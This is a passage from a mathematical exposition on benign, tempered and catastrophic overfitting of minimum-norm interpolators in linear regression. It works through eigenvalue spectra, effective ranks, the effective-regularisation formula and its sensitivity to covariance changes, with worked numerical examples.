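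As $\alpha$ falls to 1, the power law approaches the benign window, but at $\alpha = 1$ the total variance becomes infinite. A logarithmic factor can make it finite again. The first part of Theorem 6 in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* concerns the spectra

$$\lambda_i = i^{-\alpha}\,\ln^{-\beta}(i+1) .$$

If the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix decay like $k^{-\alpha} (\log k)^{-\beta}$, overfitting is benign exactly when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. If $\alpha > 1$, the effective rank of the tail grows too slowly. If $\alpha < 1$, or if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta \le 1$, the total variance is infinite.

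In the benign case, the same integrals as before give, for large $k$,

$$S_k \approx \frac{1}{(\beta-1)\ln^{\beta-1}k}, \qquad r_k \approx \frac{k\ln k}{\beta-1}, \qquad R_k \approx \frac{k\ln^2k}{(\beta-1)^2} .$$

Solving $r_k = bn$ and substituting the result into $R_k$, we get

$$\frac{k^\ast}{n} \approx \frac{b(\beta-1)}{\ln n}, \qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^\ast}} \approx \frac{\beta-1}{b\ln n} .$$

Both terms are of order $1/\ln n$, as Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026) also find in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum $\ell_q$-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*. *Dimension free ridge regression* (2022) derives the same rate for the variance and points out that the excess risk cannot fall faster.

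This rate is very slow, since halving the error requires squaring the sample size. For $\beta = 2$ and $b = 1$, the estimate $k^\ast/n + n/R_{k^\ast}$ is about 0.38 with 200 samples, 0.20 with 40,000 and 0.10 with 1.6 billion. A value of $\beta$ closer to 1 lowers the noise error but raises the total variance, which makes the signal harder to recover. Mallinar and colleagues call the condition "fragile".

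The error can fall faster if the covariance changes with the sample size $n$. Bartlett and colleagues consider the eigenvalues $\lambda_i = i^{-(1+\alpha_n)}$, for which $r_0$ is about $1/\alpha_n$ and both noise terms are of order $\alpha_n$. The spectrum is therefore benign exactly when $\alpha_n$ goes to zero and $n\alpha_n$ goes to infinity. With $\alpha_n = 1/\sqrt n$, for example, the noise error falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

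### Slow decay in finitely many dimensions

With finitely many features, the total variance is finite for any rate of decay, and the restriction on the growth of $r_k$ disappears. Even $\lambda_i = 1/i$ becomes possible if the sequence stops at some $p$. Its tail ranks are

$$r_k \approx k\ln(p/k), \qquad R_k \approx k\ln^2(p/k) ,$$

as long as $k$ is much smaller than $p$. The noise error is then of order $1/\ln(p/n)$. The sequence is benign if $p/n$ goes to infinity while $\ln p$ grows more slowly than $n$. Bartlett and colleagues print a stricter condition for this case, under which $\ln p$ must also grow faster than $\sqrt n$. Their formula for $R_k$ lacks the factor $k$, which their own relation $r_k(\Sigma)^2 = r_k(\Sigma^2)R_k(\Sigma)$ requires.

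Take $p = 20{,}000$ and $n = 200$, with $b = 1$ for illustration. The eigenvalues after the 29th have a sum of 6.519, and those after the 30th have a sum of 6.486, so

$$r_{29} = 30\times6.519 = 195.6, \qquad r_{30} = 31\times6.486 = 201.1 .$$

The second value is the first to reach 200, which makes $k^\ast = 30$. The squares of the tail eigenvalues add up to 0.03273, so $R_{30} = 6.486^2/0.03273$, or about 1,285. The estimated noise error is

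$$\frac{30}{200}+\frac{200}{1{,}285} = 0.150+0.156 = 0.306$$

times the noise variance. This is a rough figure. With $b = 2$ the cut would come after 70 directions and the estimate would be 0.44, while the approximation of Hastie and colleagues gives 0.18.

The running example has the same number of samples and almost the same number of features, but its estimate is only 0.035. The two total variances are also similar, at 10.5 and 15. The two spectra differ in how many eigenvalues lie near the implicit ridge. The running example has none, while the $1/i$ spectrum has a ridge of 0.032 and about 300 eigenvalues within a factor of ten of it.

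These intermediate directions account for most of the noise error. Thirty of them are strong enough for the head, compared with five in the running example. The next 30, out of 19,970 in the tail, supply half of the tail's sum of squares. The directions after the 200th hold 71 per cent of the tail's variance but supply only 15 per cent of its sum of squares. So most of the tail is suitable for absorbing noise, but its strongest few dozen directions keep $R_{30}$ far below the number of dimensions.

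Adding features lowers the estimate only slowly. Extending the sequence a thousandfold, to 20 million features, lowers $k^\ast$ to 14 and the estimate to 0.14.

Slower decay makes the tail flatter, but the total variance grows quickly with $p$. With $\lambda_i = i^{-1/2}$ and the same $n$ and $p$, the estimated noise error is only $0.026\sigma^2$, but the total variance is 281. This makes the implicit ridge 1.4, which is larger than the largest eigenvalue, so even a signal that lies entirely along $v_1$ loses about a third of its variance. To avoid this, $p$ has to grow more slowly than $n^2$. For a general exponent $\alpha$ below 1, Bartlett and colleagues show that the spectrum is benign exactly when $p$ grows faster than $n$ but more slowly than $n^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. Adamczak and colleagues find that for exponents below one half and a suitable $p$ in this range, the excess risk falls as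 a power of $n$ instead of a logarithm if the signal lies in the head.

### Fast decay plus a flat floor

A gap between strong and weak directions, like the one in the running example, can arise in a simple way. Suppose that the features have rapidly decaying eigenvalues, and that independent measurement noise adds the same small variance $\varepsilon_n$ in each of $p_n$ directions. The second part of Theorem 6 covers this case:

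$$\lambda_i = \gamma_i+\varepsilon_n \quad\text{for } i \le p_n, \qquad \lambda_i = 0 \quad\text{for } i > p_n ,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is within constant factors of $e^{-i/\tau}$ for some fixed $\tau$. The covariance is benign exactly when three conditions hold:

$$\frac{p_n}{n}\to\infty, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon_np_n}{n}\to0, \qquad \frac1n\ln\frac{n}{\varepsilon_np_n}\to0 .$$

The first condition ensures that the floor has many more directions than there are samples. The second and third bound the floor's total variance, $\varepsilon_np_n$, from above and below.

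The floor supplies nearly all of the tail trace, so the implicit ridge is about $\varepsilon_np_n/n$. The upper limit ensures that this ridge goes to zero. Otherwise, the interpolator would shrink even the strongest coefficients of the signal, however large $n$ became.

The lower limit keeps the head small. A direction belongs to the head as long as its decaying part $\gamma_i$ exceeds the implicit ridge, which gives

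$$k^\ast \approx \tau\ln\frac{n}{\varepsilon_np_n} .$$

Reducing the floor's total variance increases $k^\ast$ only logarithmically, so $k^\ast$ reaches a fixed fraction of $n$ only if that variance is exponentially small in $n$.

The next table shows how much a floor $\varepsilon$ can matter when added to halving eigenvalues. It uses $\lambda_i = 2^{-i}+\varepsilon$ with 20,000 directions and 200 samples. The cut uses $b = 1$, and the errors come from the approximation of Hastie and colleagues. The last column gives the share of its variance that a signal along $v_1$ loses.

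| Total variance of the floor | $k^\ast$ | Noise error | Signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | $0.010\sigma^2$ | 81% |
| 10 | 4 | $0.023\sigma^2$ | 0.8% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 40 | $0.25\sigma^2$ | almost none |
| $10^{-50}$ | 173 | $5.5\sigma^2$ | almost none |

Without a floor, the noise error was about $138\sigma^2$. A floor with a total variance of 10 reduces it to $0.023\sigma^2$, although it adds only 0.0005 to each eigenvalue, which is a tenth of $1/n$. Changes this small can also do harm. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) gives a case in which a perturbation smaller than $1/n$ turns benign overfitting into tempered overfitting.

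The floor also gives a much better rate than the boundary case in infinite dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues show that $R_{k^\ast}$ is of order $\min(n^2, p_n)$. If $p_n = n^2$ and $\varepsilon_n = 1/n^2$, the tail term is therefore of order $1/n$, and the head term is of order $(\ln n)/n$.

### The spectra compared

The following table lists the orders of magnitude for large $n$, without constant factors.

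| Eigenvalues | $r_0/n$ | $k^\ast/n$ | $n/R_{k^\ast}$ | Benign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_n$ equal to 1, with $p_n \ge bn$ | $p_n/n$ | 0 | $n/p_n$ | never |
| $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$ | $1/n$ | constant | constant | no, tempered |
| $e^{-i/\tau}$ | $1/n$ | infinite | no valid cut | no, catastrophic |
| $i^{-1}\ln^{-\beta}(i+1)$ with $\beta > 1$ | $1/n$ | $1/\ln n$ | $1/\ln n$ | yes, but slowly |
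| $i^{-(1+\alpha_n)}$ | $1/(n\alpha_n)$ | $\alpha_n$ | $\alpha_n$ | if $\alpha_n \to 0$ and $n\alpha_n \to \infty$ |
| $1/i$ for $i \le p_n$ | $(\ln p_n)/n$ | $1/\ln(p_n/n)$ | $1/\ln(p_n/n)$ | if $p_n/n \to \infty$ and $(\ln p_n)/n \to 0$ |
| $i^{-1/2}$ for $i \le p_n$ | $\sqrt{p_n}/n$ | $n/p_n$ | $(n/p_n)\ln(p_n/n)$ | if $p_n/n \to \infty$ and $p_n/n^2 \to 0$ |
| $e^{-i/\tau}+1/n^2$ for $i \le n^2$ | $1/n$ | $(\ln n)/n$ | $1/n$ | yes |
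| 5 equal to 1; $n^2/2$ equal to $20/n^2$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | yes |

The last row is the running example, extended to other sample sizes.

Bartlett and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting is unusual in infinite dimensions, where the eigenvalues must decay at a very specific rate. They consider it typical when the number of dimensions is large but finite and the tail eigenvalues are constant or fall slowly.

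This conclusion depends on letting the number of features grow faster than the sample. For any fixed finite-dimensional covariance, $n$ eventually reaches $p$, and interpolating noisy data stops being harmless well before that. Mallinar and colleagues argue that the realistic limit keeps the task's dimension fixed while the amount of data grows, and they expect tempered overfitting to be common in that limit.

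## How accurate is the effective-rank estimate, and can a small change in the covariance overturn it?

Bartlett and colleagues proved that the estimate $k^\ast/n+n/R_{k^\ast}$ matches the noise error up to constant factors, but their theorem does not give the values of those factors. In the running example, the estimate of 0.035 was close to the more accurate figure of 0.033. For the eigenvalues $1/i$, however, the estimate was 0.306 or 0.44, depending on the constant $b$, while the more accurate figure was 0.18.

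A formula with no cut and no unknown constants gives the more accurate figures. It can also be used to calculate how much the error changes when the covariance changes. This matters because analysts rarely know the covariance exactly, and a model's features change during training.

### A formula without unknown constants

The effective regularisation $\kappa$ is the number that solves

$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa} = n .$$

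As $\kappa$ grows from zero, the left-hand side falls steadily from the number of nonzero eigenvalues to zero. There is therefore exactly one solution whenever more than $n$ eigenvalues are nonzero. Now add up the squares of the same fractions:

$$\mathrm{df}_2 = \sum_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2 .$$

The letters stand for "degrees of freedom". The two parts of the excess risk are then approximately

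$$\text{noise error} \approx \sigma^2\,\frac{\mathrm{df}_2}{n-\mathrm{df}_2}, \qquad \text{bias} \approx \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{df}_2/n}\,\sum_i\lambda_i\,\theta_i^{\ast2}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2 .$$

In the running example, $\kappa$ solves

$$\frac{5}{1+\kappa}+\frac{10}{0.0005+\kappa} = 200 ,$$

which gives $\kappa \approx 0.0507$. The five large directions contribute 4.53 to $\mathrm{df}_2$ and the 20,000 small ones contribute 1.91. The noise error is therefore $6.43/(200-6.43)$, or 0.033, times the noise variance. The effective-rank estimate replaces 4.53 by 5 and 1.91 by 2, and it divides by 200 instead of 193.57.

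We can check the approximation against an exact answer when the eigenvalues are equal. If $p$ eigenvalues equal 1, each fraction is $n/p$, so $\mathrm{df}_2 = n^2/p$. The formulas then give a noise error of $\sigma^2n/(p-n)$ and a bias of $\lVert\theta^\ast\rVert^2(1-n/p)$. Belkin, Hsu and Xu calculated the exact averages for Gaussian features, which differ only in that the noise error has $p-n-1$ in the denominator instead of $p-n$. For the harmful problem with 400 equal eigenvalues, the approximate noise error is $\sigma^2$ and the exact value is $1.005\sigma^2$.

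### Where κ comes from

The fractions $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$ approximate the numbers $h_i$ from the noise calculation, which measure how much of each eigenvector lies in the span of the training inputs. Those numbers had the form

$$h_i = \frac{q_i}{1+q_i}, \qquad q_i = \lambda_i\,z_i^\top A_{-i}^{-1}z_i ,$$

where $A_{-i}$ is the Gram matrix without direction $i$. The vector $z_i$ is independent of $A_{-i}$, so the quadratic form is usually close to its mean, the trace of $A_{-i}^{-1}$. Deleting one direction out of very many hardly changes this trace. If we write $1/\kappa$ for the trace of $A^{-1}$, then $q_i \approx \lambda_i/\kappa$ and $h_i \approx \lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$. Since the $h_i$ add up to $n$, the equation for $\kappa$ follows.

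If the tail Gram matrix is exactly $S_kI$ and the head is small, the trace of $A^{-1}$ is about $n/S_k$, and $\kappa$ is close to the implicit ridge $S_k/n$. In the example, the implicit ridge is 0.05 and $\kappa$ is 0.0507.

The same replacement works for the noise error. Direction $i$ contributes $\lambda_i^2\,z_i^\top A_{-i}^{-2}z_i/(1+q_i)^2$, so the total is about $\kappa^2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^{-2})\,\mathrm{df}_2$. To find $\mathrm{tr}(A^{-2})$, add a small penalty $\nu$ to the Gram matrix and let $1/\kappa$ be the trace of $(A+\nu I)^{-1}$. The fractions now add up to slightly less than $n$:

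$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa} = n-\frac{\nu}{\kappa} .$$

At $\nu = 0$, the derivative of $\kappa$ with respect to $\nu$ is $1/(n-\mathrm{df}_2)$. Since $1/\kappa = \mathrm{tr}((A+\nu I)^{-1})$, the derivative of $1/\kappa$ there is $-\mathrm{tr}(A^{-2})$. By the chain rule, $\kappa^2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^{-2}) = 1/(n-\mathrm{df}_2)$, which gives the formula for the noise error.

The factor $n/(n-\mathrm{df}_2)$ measures how uneven the Gram matrix's eigenvalues are, and would be 1 if they were all equal. In the harmful problem it is 2, which accounts for the gap between the noise error and the earlier lower bound of 0.5.

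Cheng and Montanari, in *Dimension free ridge regression*, describe an equivalent problem that yields both formulas at once. For each direction, an analyst receives one noisy measurement of $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\theta_i^\ast$, with noise variance $\omega^2/n$, and applies ridge regression with penalty $\kappa$. The expected error in this problem is

$$R = \sum_i\lambda_i\,\theta_i^{\ast2}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2+\omega^2\,\frac{\mathrm{df}_2}{n} .$$

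The noise level must satisfy $\omega^2 = \sigma^2+R$, so the noise in the measurements is as large as the interpolator's error in predicting new responses. Substituting this and solving for $R$ gives the bias plus the noise error. If there is no signal, $\mathrm{df}_2/n$ is also the share of the interpolator's total squared error that comes from fitting noise. We call this ratio the noise share, and it is 3.2 per cent in the running example.

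### What theorems and simulations say about the formula

The argument above replaces random quantities with their averages, and justifying this rigorously takes much more work. A deterministic equivalent is a theorem that a random quantity, such as the excess risk for a given sample, is close to a fixed formula.

Hastie and colleagues proved an approximation of the excess risk for features of the form $x = \Sigma^{1/2}z$, where $z$ has independent, identically distributed entries. They require the ratio of features to samples to stay between fixed bounds. Cheng and Montanari point out that this theorem controls the absolute error of the approximation, which can be larger than the excess risk itself when that risk goes to zero, as it does in benign overfitting.

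Cheng and Montanari instead bound the relative error, for any number of features, including infinitely many. The entries of $z$ can be independent and sub-Gaussian, or dependent if every convex function of $z$ with bounded slope stays close to its mean. For the bias, the theorem also needs $\sum_i\theta_i^{\ast2}/\lambda_i$ to be finite, so the signal has to fade quickly in the low-variance directions. They believe this condition is an artefact of their proof. With a well-chosen ridge penalty and eigenvalues that fall like a power of $i$, the relative error is close to order $1/n$ for the noise term and $1/\sqrt n$ for the bias. Exact interpolation, which they treat as the limit of a vanishing penalty, is harder and requires a lower bound on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the sample covariance.

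In *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) prove relative bounds that also cover non-linear kernels. They acknowledge that the formula requires the kernel's exact eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, and that their assumptions about the features are hard to verify.

In simulations with Gaussian features, the formula is accurate even for modest sample sizes. In *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli compared it with the average excess risk over 100 simulated datasets. Each dataset had 150 samples, about 3,000 features, a random signal and a noise variance of 0.25.

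| Eigenvalues | Noise share | Excess risk, formula | Excess risk, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i^{-1/2}$ | 0.080 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| $i^{-1}$ | 0.217 | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| $i^{-3/2}$ | 0.380 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 5 large, the rest small and equal | 0.079 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

They repeated the test for two of these spectra with coordinates that were $+1$ or $-1$ instead of normally distributed, and with small ridge penalties. The largest discrepancy was 4.2 per cent.

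### How the formula relates to the effective ranks

A short calculation by Laitinen Imanov and colleagues connects the two approaches. Let $k$ be the number of eigenvalues at least $\kappa$, and suppose $k \le n/2$. Each head direction has $\lambda_i \ge \kappa$, so its fraction lies between $1/2$ and 1. Each tail direction has $\lambda_i < \kappa$, so its fraction lies between $\lambda_i/(2\kappa)$ and $\lambda_i/\kappa$.

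All the fractions add up to $n$, and the head supplies at most $n/2$ of that. The tail fractions therefore add up to something between $n/2$ and $n$, which forces $\kappa$ to lie between half and twice the implicit ridge $S_k/n$. Squaring the fractions and adding them up gives

$$\frac14\left(\frac kn+\frac{n}{4R_k}\right) \le \frac{\mathrm{df}_2}{n} \le \frac kn+\frac{4n}{R_k} .$$

The effective-rank expression and the noise share always agree up to explicit constants. In the running example, the lower and upper bounds are 0.007 and 0.065, and the true share is 0.032.

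Cheng and Montanari give a similar upper bound in which the tail term also contains the square of $\lambda_k/\lambda_{k+1}$. That bound works for smooth spectra but is useless when a large gap follows the head, as in the running example, where the ratio is 2,000.

For power laws one can compare the estimate with the true limit directly. Let $\lambda_i = i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, so that the fractions are $1/(1+\kappa i^\alpha)$. When $n$ is large, $\kappa$ is small, and the sums are close to integrals:

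$$n \approx \kappa^{-1/\alpha}I_1, \qquad \mathrm{df}_2 \approx \kappa^{-1/\alpha}I_2, \qquad I_m = \int_0^\infty\frac{du}{(1+u^\alpha)^m} .$$

Integrating $I_1$ by parts gives

$$I_1 = \int_0^\infty\frac{\alpha u^\alpha}{(1+u^\alpha)^2}\,du = \alpha\,(I_1-I_2) ,$$

so $I_2/I_1 = 1-1/\alpha$. The noise share tends to $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$, and the noise error tends to $\sigma^2(\alpha-1)$. Mallinar and colleagues found this limit through a cancellation of complicated terms and suspected that there was a simpler way to get it.

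With $b = 1$, the effective-rank estimate for the same spectrum tends to

$$(\alpha-1)+\frac{\alpha-1}{2\alpha-1} = (\alpha-1)\,\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha-1} .$$

The effective-rank estimate is too high by a factor between 1 and 2. For $\alpha = 1.1$, the estimate is 0.18 and the true limit is 0.10.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues apply the terms benign, tempered and catastrophic to any rule that turns a sample into a predictor, even if the predictor does not fit the sample exactly.

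One-nearest-neighbour prediction is an old example of the tempered case. It copies the response of the closest training input, including that response's noise, so its excess risk tends to $\sigma^2$.

For the minimum-norm interpolator, the noise share $\mathrm{df}_2/n$ tells the three cases apart. Fitting noise is benign if the share tends to 0, tempered if it tends to a number strictly between 0 and 1, and catastrophic if it tends to 1. The denominator of the noise error explains the last case:

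$$n-\mathrm{df}_2 = \sum_ih_i(1-h_i) .$$

A direction adds little to this sum if its $h_i$ is close to 1. When each eigenvalue is half the previous one, the first $n$ or so directions have $h_i$ close to 1, the later ones have $h_i$ close to 0, and only a few lie in between. The sum is then about $1/\ln 2$, or 1.44, for every large $n$. The noise error is about $\sigma^2(n-1.44)/1.44$, which gives the $138\sigma^2$ quoted earlier for 200 samples.

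In the benign case, nearly all of the total $n$ comes from a huge number of directions with tiny $h_i$, so the sum is close to $n$ and $\mathrm{df}_2$ is small by comparison. With a power law, a fixed proportion of directions have intermediate $h_i$ whatever the sample size, so more data does not change the balance.

Mallinar and colleagues started from an approximation that physicists had derived without full rigour and checked the result by simulation. With Gaussian features and exact power-law spectra, the interpolator's total squared error at 1,024 samples was close to the predicted $\alpha\sigma^2$ over a range of exponents.

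### A small change that does harm

Two covariances can be almost identical by the usual measures of matrix distance and still fall into different classes. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues start with one eigenvalue equal to 1 and $n^2$ eigenvalues equal to $1/n^2$, for which the noise error vanishes as $n$ grows. They then raise $n$ of the small eigenvalues from $1/n^2$ to $1/n$.

The difference has largest eigenvalue below $1/n$ and Frobenius norm below $1/\sqrt n$. Both go to zero, while the corresponding norms of the original matrix are at least 1. Only about one eigenvalue in $n$ changes, so the eigenvalue histograms converge as well.

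To find the new noise error, write $\kappa = K/n$. The $n$ raised directions contribute $n/(1+K)$ to the equation for $\kappa$, the remaining small ones contribute about $n/K$, and the single large one contributes at most 1. Dividing by $n$ gives, in the limit,

$$\frac{1}{1+K}+\frac1K = 1 ,$$

whose solution is the golden ratio, about 1.618. The noise share tends to $1/(1+K)^2$, or 0.146, and the noise error to about $0.17\sigma^2$. In simulations with 240 samples and 57,600 features, the share was 0.151, compared with 0.148 from the formula at that size.

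Raising the eigenvalues lowers $R_1$ from $n^2$ to about $4n$, so the estimate $n/R_1$ rises from $1/n$ to about 0.25. An analyst who knows the spectrum will therefore not be misled. An analyst who has only estimated the covariance could be, because a small error in matrix norm does not guarantee that the effective ranks are accurate.

A similar change has a similar effect in the running example. Raising 200 of the 20,000 small eigenvalues from 0.0005 to 0.05, which is close to $\kappa$, increases the noise error from $0.033\sigma^2$ to $0.20\sigma^2$, even though no eigenvalue moves by more than 5 per cent of the largest one.

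### Why the eigenvalues near κ matter most

Laitinen Imanov and colleagues calculate how the noise share responds to a small proportional change in one eigenvalue:

$$\frac{\partial(\mathrm{df}_2/n)}{\partial\log\lambda_j} = \frac2n\,h_j(1-h_j)\,(h_j-\bar h) .$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of the $h_i$, weighted by $h_i(1-h_i)$. The factor $h_j(1-h_j)$ is at most $\lambda_j/\kappa$ and at most $\kappa/\lambda_j$, so an eigenvalue has less influence the further it is above or below $\kappa$. A direction whose eigenvalue is far above $\kappa$ already adds about $1/n$ to the error and cannot add much more, while one whose eigenvalue is far below $\kappa$ absorbs almost none of the noise.

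For the 20,000 eigenvalues $1/i$ and 200 samples, $\kappa$ is about 0.032, close to the 31st eigenvalue. A given percentage change in one eigenvalue affects the noise share most when that eigenvalue is around the 14th. The same change has about a fifth as much effect in the first eigenvalue and less than a four-hundredth as much in the 10,000th. Raising the 10,000th reduces the noise share slightly.

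This applies to changes in one eigenvalue at a time, but the many weak directions together still determine $\kappa$. If all 20,000 small eigenvalues in the running example double, $\kappa$ also doubles, and the share of the signal lost in the five large directions rises from 0.24 to 0.87 per cent.

Two of the paper's bounds limit what such joint changes can do. If no eigenvalue changes by more than a factor $c$, the noise share changes by at most a factor $c^4$. An eigenvalue that is 10 per cent too low is off by a factor of $1/0.9$, so errors of up to 10 per cent in every eigenvalue change the noise share by at most a factor of $1/0.9^4$, or about 1.52. If some eigenvalues move further, the noise share still changes by at most $8/(27n)$ times the total distance they move on a logarithmic scale, and this constant is the best possible. The distances are measured after the best common rescaling,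 since multiplying every eigenvalue by the same number doesn't change the noise share. In the example with the golden ratio, $n$ eigenvalues each move by $\log n$. The total distance, $n \log n$, is far larger than $n$, so the damage is consistent with the bound.

### Large changes that do little

Changing the covariance in only a few directions has a limited effect on fitted noise, even if the change is large. If two covariances differ by a matrix of rank $k$, their noise shares differ by at most $3k/n$.

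- By Weyl's inequalities, a change of rank $k$ alters the number of eigenvalues above any given level by at most $k$.
- With $\kappa$ held at its old value, $\sum_ih_i$ and $\sum_ih_i^2$ therefore each change by at most $k$.
- Moving $\kappa$ to its new value brings $\sum_ih_i$ back to $n$. All the $h_i$ move in the same direction, by at most $k$ in total.
- Each $h_i$ is at most 1, so its square moves at most twice as far as $h_i$ itself. This adds at most $2k$ to the change in $\sum_ih_i^2$.

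Replacing $k$ of many equal small eigenvalues with very large ones raises the share by about $k/n$, so the bound is at most three times too large. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues simulated this with 200 samples and 4,000 equal eigenvalues, multiplying up to 80 of them by up to a million. The results matched the formula to within two standard errors. In the running example, multiplying all five large eigenvalues by a million raises the noise error only from $0.033\sigma^2$ to $0.036\sigma^2$.

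Changing one eigenvalue can greatly increase the error in recovering the signal, even when it barely affects the noise error. Suppose one of the five directions with large eigenvalues has a signal with a variance of 1. If that direction's eigenvalue falls from 1 to 0.0005 and the signal's variance stays the same, the noise error drops slightly, to $0.029\sigma^2$, but the error in recovering the signal rises from 0.0024 to 1.01. The paper's bound for the bias accordingly depends on how much signal variance crosses the region around $\kappa$.

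All these results describe the formula, so they apply to an actual interpolator only where the formula is accurate. In one experiment, Laitinen Imanov and colleagues took a network with 1,024 hidden units, changed its first layer by a single large gradient step, and fitted pure noise to the resulting features with 256 samples. As the step size increased, the largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance rose from 5 to 615, while the noise share predicted by the formula changed only from 0.53 to 0.50. Simulations agreed with the formula to within 0.034 for all step sizes but the largest, where the true share was 0.65. They attribute the gap to saturated hidden units, which made the features far from Gaussian. The formula failed in a similar way in one of their experiments with real images.

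### Joining two sets of features

Analysts often combine two sets of measurements of the same object, such as readings from two sensors. The joint covariance then depends on the correlations between the sets as well as on the covariance of each. Liu and Xia ask whether interpolation is benign for the combined data when it is benign for each set separately.

If two sets of variables each have a benign covariance in the sense of Bartlett and colleagues, meaning that $r_0/n$, $k^\ast/n$ and $n/R_{k^\ast}$ go to zero, then their joint covariance is also benign, whatever the correlations are. Liu and Xia also show that the choice of the constant $b$ in the definition of $k^\ast$ does not affect whether a sequence of covariances meets these conditions.

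The proof removes both heads, which together have far fewer than $n$ directions, and joins the two tails. The trace of the joined tail is the sum of the two traces, its largest eigenvalue is at most the sum of the two largest eigenvalues, and the sum of its squared eigenvalues is at most twice the combined sum for the separate tails. Correlation can therefore lower the tail effective ranks only by constant factors, and putting back the few head directions does not change this. The condition on $r_0$ still holds because the joint $r_0$ is at most the sum of the separate ones.

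Suppose, for instance, that we join the features of the running example to a second set with the same covariance. If the second set is an exact copy of the first, every nonzero eigenvalue doubles and the noise error stays at $0.033\sigma^2$. If it is independent of the first, the joint covariance has ten large and 40,000 small eigenvalues, and the noise error is $0.048\sigma^2$.

When at least one set fails the conditions, the joint covariance may satisfy or fail them, and it can satisfy them even when both sets fail. In one of Liu and Xia's constructions, the first set has a strong direction but only a multiple of $n$ tail directions with appreciable variance, so fitting noise does harm. The second has about $n^3$ equal eigenvalues, so fitting noise does little harm but the signal is lost. The combined set has both a strong direction and a long flat tail. In simulations, the excess risk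 stayed near 0.20 and 1 for the separate sets and fell below 0.0001 for the combined set.

Another construction adds a small independent disturbance to a benign set of features and joins the disturbed features to the original ones. The total variance of the disturbance is about $c/n$ for a constant $c$, so it vanishes as the sample grows. But this variance is spread over $cn$ directions with variance $1/n^2$ each, and the implicit ridge $\kappa$ of the disturbed features is of the same order. The variances of these directions are therefore near $\kappa$, where they do the most harm. For $c = 6$, the formula gives a limiting noise error of $0.13\sigma^2$ for the disturbed features alone and $0.10\sigma^2$ for both sets together.

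Liu and Xia's most surprising example combines two problems that are both benign, although neither covariance is. The first set has one strong feature $a$ with variance 1, and $n^3$ weak features with a total variance of $n\sqrt{\ln n}$. The second has $a+u$ in place of $a$, where $u$ is independent of $a$ and has variance $1/\ln n$, and nearly the same weak features. The response is

$$y = \frac{a}{\sqrt{\ln n}}-u\sqrt{\ln n} .$$

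The first set can predict only the part of $y$ that contains $a$, which has variance $1/\ln n$. The rest has variance 1 and acts as noise. The interpolator loses most of the predictable part, but this loss vanishes as $n$ grows. The second set does not help predict $y$, because $a+u$ is uncorrelated with it. The interpolator therefore has no signal to lose, and the weak features absorb the noise.

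With both sets, subtracting $a$ from $a+u$ gives $u$, so the best linear predictor makes no error. But this predictor relies on a direction whose variance is only about $1/(2\ln n)$, while the implicit ridge grows as about $2\sqrt{\ln n}$. The interpolator therefore shrinks the coefficient in that direction almost to zero, and its excess risk tends to 1.

For both separate sets, $r_0/n$ grows without limit, so neither covariance meets the spectral conditions. Overfitting was benign only because the signal was vanishing or absent. The interpolator's total squared error on new data is close to 1 in all three cases, so joining the sets does not make its predictions worse. The excess risk rises because the best linear predictor's error falls from about 1 to zero, while the interpolator cannot use the new information.

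## Does effective rank also decide the matter for other norms and for classification?

Every bound so far has used the explicit formula for the minimum-norm interpolator, which holds only for the Euclidean norm. For Gaussian data, Koehler and colleagues derived bounds using only the facts that an interpolator fits the sample exactly and has a small norm. In the Euclidean case, their method recovers the benign conditions. For other norms, it gives new effective ranks. Interpolation is harmless when these are large enough, but these ranks alone no longer determine whether it is. In classification, the larger effective rank plays the same role, but the requirement on the signal is weaker.

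### A bound for every interpolator of small norm

Let $L(\theta)$ be the total expected squared error on new data, which is $\sigma^2$ plus the excess risk, and let $S_k$ again be the tail trace. Koehler and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every $\theta$ that fits the data exactly and has norm at most $B$ satisfies

$$L(\theta) \le (1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2S_k}{n} ,$$

provided that $B \ge \lVert\theta^\ast\rVert$. They also show that a short interpolator exists:

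$$\lVert\hat\theta\rVert \le \lVert\theta^\ast\rVert + \sqrt{1+\epsilon}\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{S_k}} .$$

Using this norm as $B$ gives

$$L(\hat\theta) \le (1+\gamma)(1+\epsilon)\left(\sigma+\lVert\theta^\ast\rVert\sqrt{\frac{S_k}{n}}\right)^2 .$$

The tail trace cancels out of the noise term. A larger tail makes the inputs longer, which raises the first bound, but it also lets weights with a smaller norm fit the noise.

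For a fixed probability, $\gamma$ is of order $1/\sqrt{r_k}+\sqrt{k/n}+1/\sqrt n$, and $\epsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt{r_k}+1/\sqrt n+n/R_k$. Since $R_k \le r_k^2$, a large $R_k$ forces $r_k$ to be large too. The total error therefore tends to $\sigma^2$ if

$$\frac kn\to0, \qquad \frac n{R_k}\to0, \qquad \lVert\theta^\ast\rVert^2\,\frac{S_k}n\to0 .$$

The two ranks enter at different steps, and a theorem of Gordon's about Gaussian processes shows where. It allows one to replace the $n$ equations $X\theta = \mathbf y$ by a single inequality. Leave out the head for simplicity, and let $g$ be one Gaussian vector with covariance $\Sigma$. Up to small errors, the inequality is

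$$L(\theta) \le \frac{\big(g^\top(\theta-\theta^\ast)\big)^2}{n} .$$

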